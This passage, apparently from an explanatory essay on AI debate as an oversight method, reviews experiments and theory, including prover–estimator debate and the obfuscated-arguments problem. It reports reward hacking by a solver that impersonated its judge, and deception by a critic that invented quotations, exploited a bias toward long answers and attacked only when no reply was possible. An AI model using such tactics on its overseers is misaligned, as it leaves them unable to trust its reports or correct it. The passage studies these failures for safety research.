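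Kenton and colleagues trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the version without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising after the solutions' real accuracy had started to fall. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task well. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%.

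Adding a critic that earned reward when the solver lost it kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, only slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic and below the 77.3% reached when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling.

The critic also learned to win in ways other than telling the truth. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this. Jacquemet and colleagues' oath, which also had no penalty behind it, worked better on people. The reward overrode bad instructions too, and a solver told to give wrong answers gradually learned to solve the problems correctly.

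When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of criticism, the critic quickly won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. They had to cap criticism at 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training without such limits probably teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default. A cap also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

When the judge was weakened by having to answer briefly and without working through the problem, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. An automatic check would have caught the invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the criticism also helped, as redirect does in Fluet and Lanzi's model, and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. With the stronger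 judge, the reply made no difference.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems in 2026, and their critic raised more false alarms. It learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions became more accurate, perhaps because a correct answer was still slightly more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. So false alarms don't necessarily ruin training, but they make the verdicts less useful to anyone who reads them.

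The problem may be hard to fix even with reliable labels. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it didn't have to persuade anyone. Knowing the truth and getting a weak judge to accept it seem to be separate skills, as Cotton's lawyer found with the jury that believed Jennifer Thompson.

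### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knew which half contained the false number. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument in which the opponent knows there is a mistake but can't say where. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. The honest debater says the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a test that proves it. The dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false, but showing which would mean finding out where the factors lie. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater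 can say the same about the proof behind the test.

A judge might notice that these two arguments look different, but Barnes and Christiano worried more about dishonest arguments that looked much like honest ones. In their physics puzzles, such as one about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a dishonest argument had many plausible steps, and almost any step the judge checked was right.

This removes the advantage that let a short debate settle a long question. With a million numbers, an opponent who knows where the false count is can expose it in twenty challenges. An opponent who can't tell which half contains it has to guess correctly twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts. Questioning copies doesn't help, because they don't know where the mistake is either. Cross-examination has the same weakness when an eyewitness is honestly mistaken.

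In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game, called prover–estimator debate. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe it in *When Debate Fails*, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough to check. The prover earns reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

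The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose a false argument has 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 95% chance of being true. To profit, the prover must pick a step for which that estimate is wrong. But it can't tell the steps apart, so whichever it picks will be true 95% of the time, and it gains nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

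The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The 20-step argument fails this condition because raising each step from 95% to 100% turns a false conclusion into a true one. An honest prover has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every step being certain. Some true claims may have no such argument, and for those claims the protocol doesn't guarantee that the honest side will win.

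The guarantee also assumes that both players have found nearly the best strategies, which learning systems may not do. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a small language model to play the game, using questions about stories. They report that the players repeatedly learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or fell into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, not to the models' size. But each model had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is very small by current standards, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the theory will work easily in practice, but it can't show that larger models would fail too.

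### No later trial

Courts sometimes overturn a verdict years later, as they did for Cotton and Glossip. In AI debate, the judge's verdict becomes a training reward, and usually nobody revisits it. A lie that the judge believes goes unpunished and makes similar lies more likely.

The researchers who measured reward hacking could detect it because they had the right answers, and somebody with those answers could have stopped the training when accuracy peaked. Kenton and colleagues point out that on tasks without known answers, which are the ones that need debate, nobody would know when to stop. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because those problems have known answers. Neither group has shown that its results carry over to tasks such as judging a research proposal, where persuasive but false arguments may be harder to reject than in mathematics.

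A similar gap appears after training. Irving and colleagues expect people to use the trained system without running a debate each time. With no opponent or judge, nothing then exposes or punishes a false answer. Whether the honesty it learned in debates lasts under those conditions is a further empirical question that none of these debate experiments settles.

Trainers could imitate a later trial by rechecking a sample of old debates once the facts are known, for instance when an experiment that the debaters argued over is finished. Suppose these checks expose 1% of wrong answers, a win is worth 1 point, and an honest system is right 90% of the time. By the formula for Cooter and Emons's penalty, the penalty for each exposed answer would have to be at least 125 points to make lying unprofitable. Trainers could impose a penalty that size because an AI system, unlike a witness, isn't limited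 by its savings. But an honest system would still lose an average of an eighth of a point per debate for its mistakes, and might learn to give vague answers that no later fact could contradict. A rare, heavy penalty could also make training erratic. This is only a calculation, and the method works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

Old debates would be easier to reopen than old trials. By the time new evidence appears, a human witness may have died or forgotten the event. Developers who kept the version of the system that debated can question it again, with its memory unchanged, as many times as they like. They can also question a fresh copy that hasn't seen the new evidence and check whether its story fits that evidence. However, training will have shaped the copy to persuade the original judge, so developers would need to check its answers against the new evidence,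 not just against each other.
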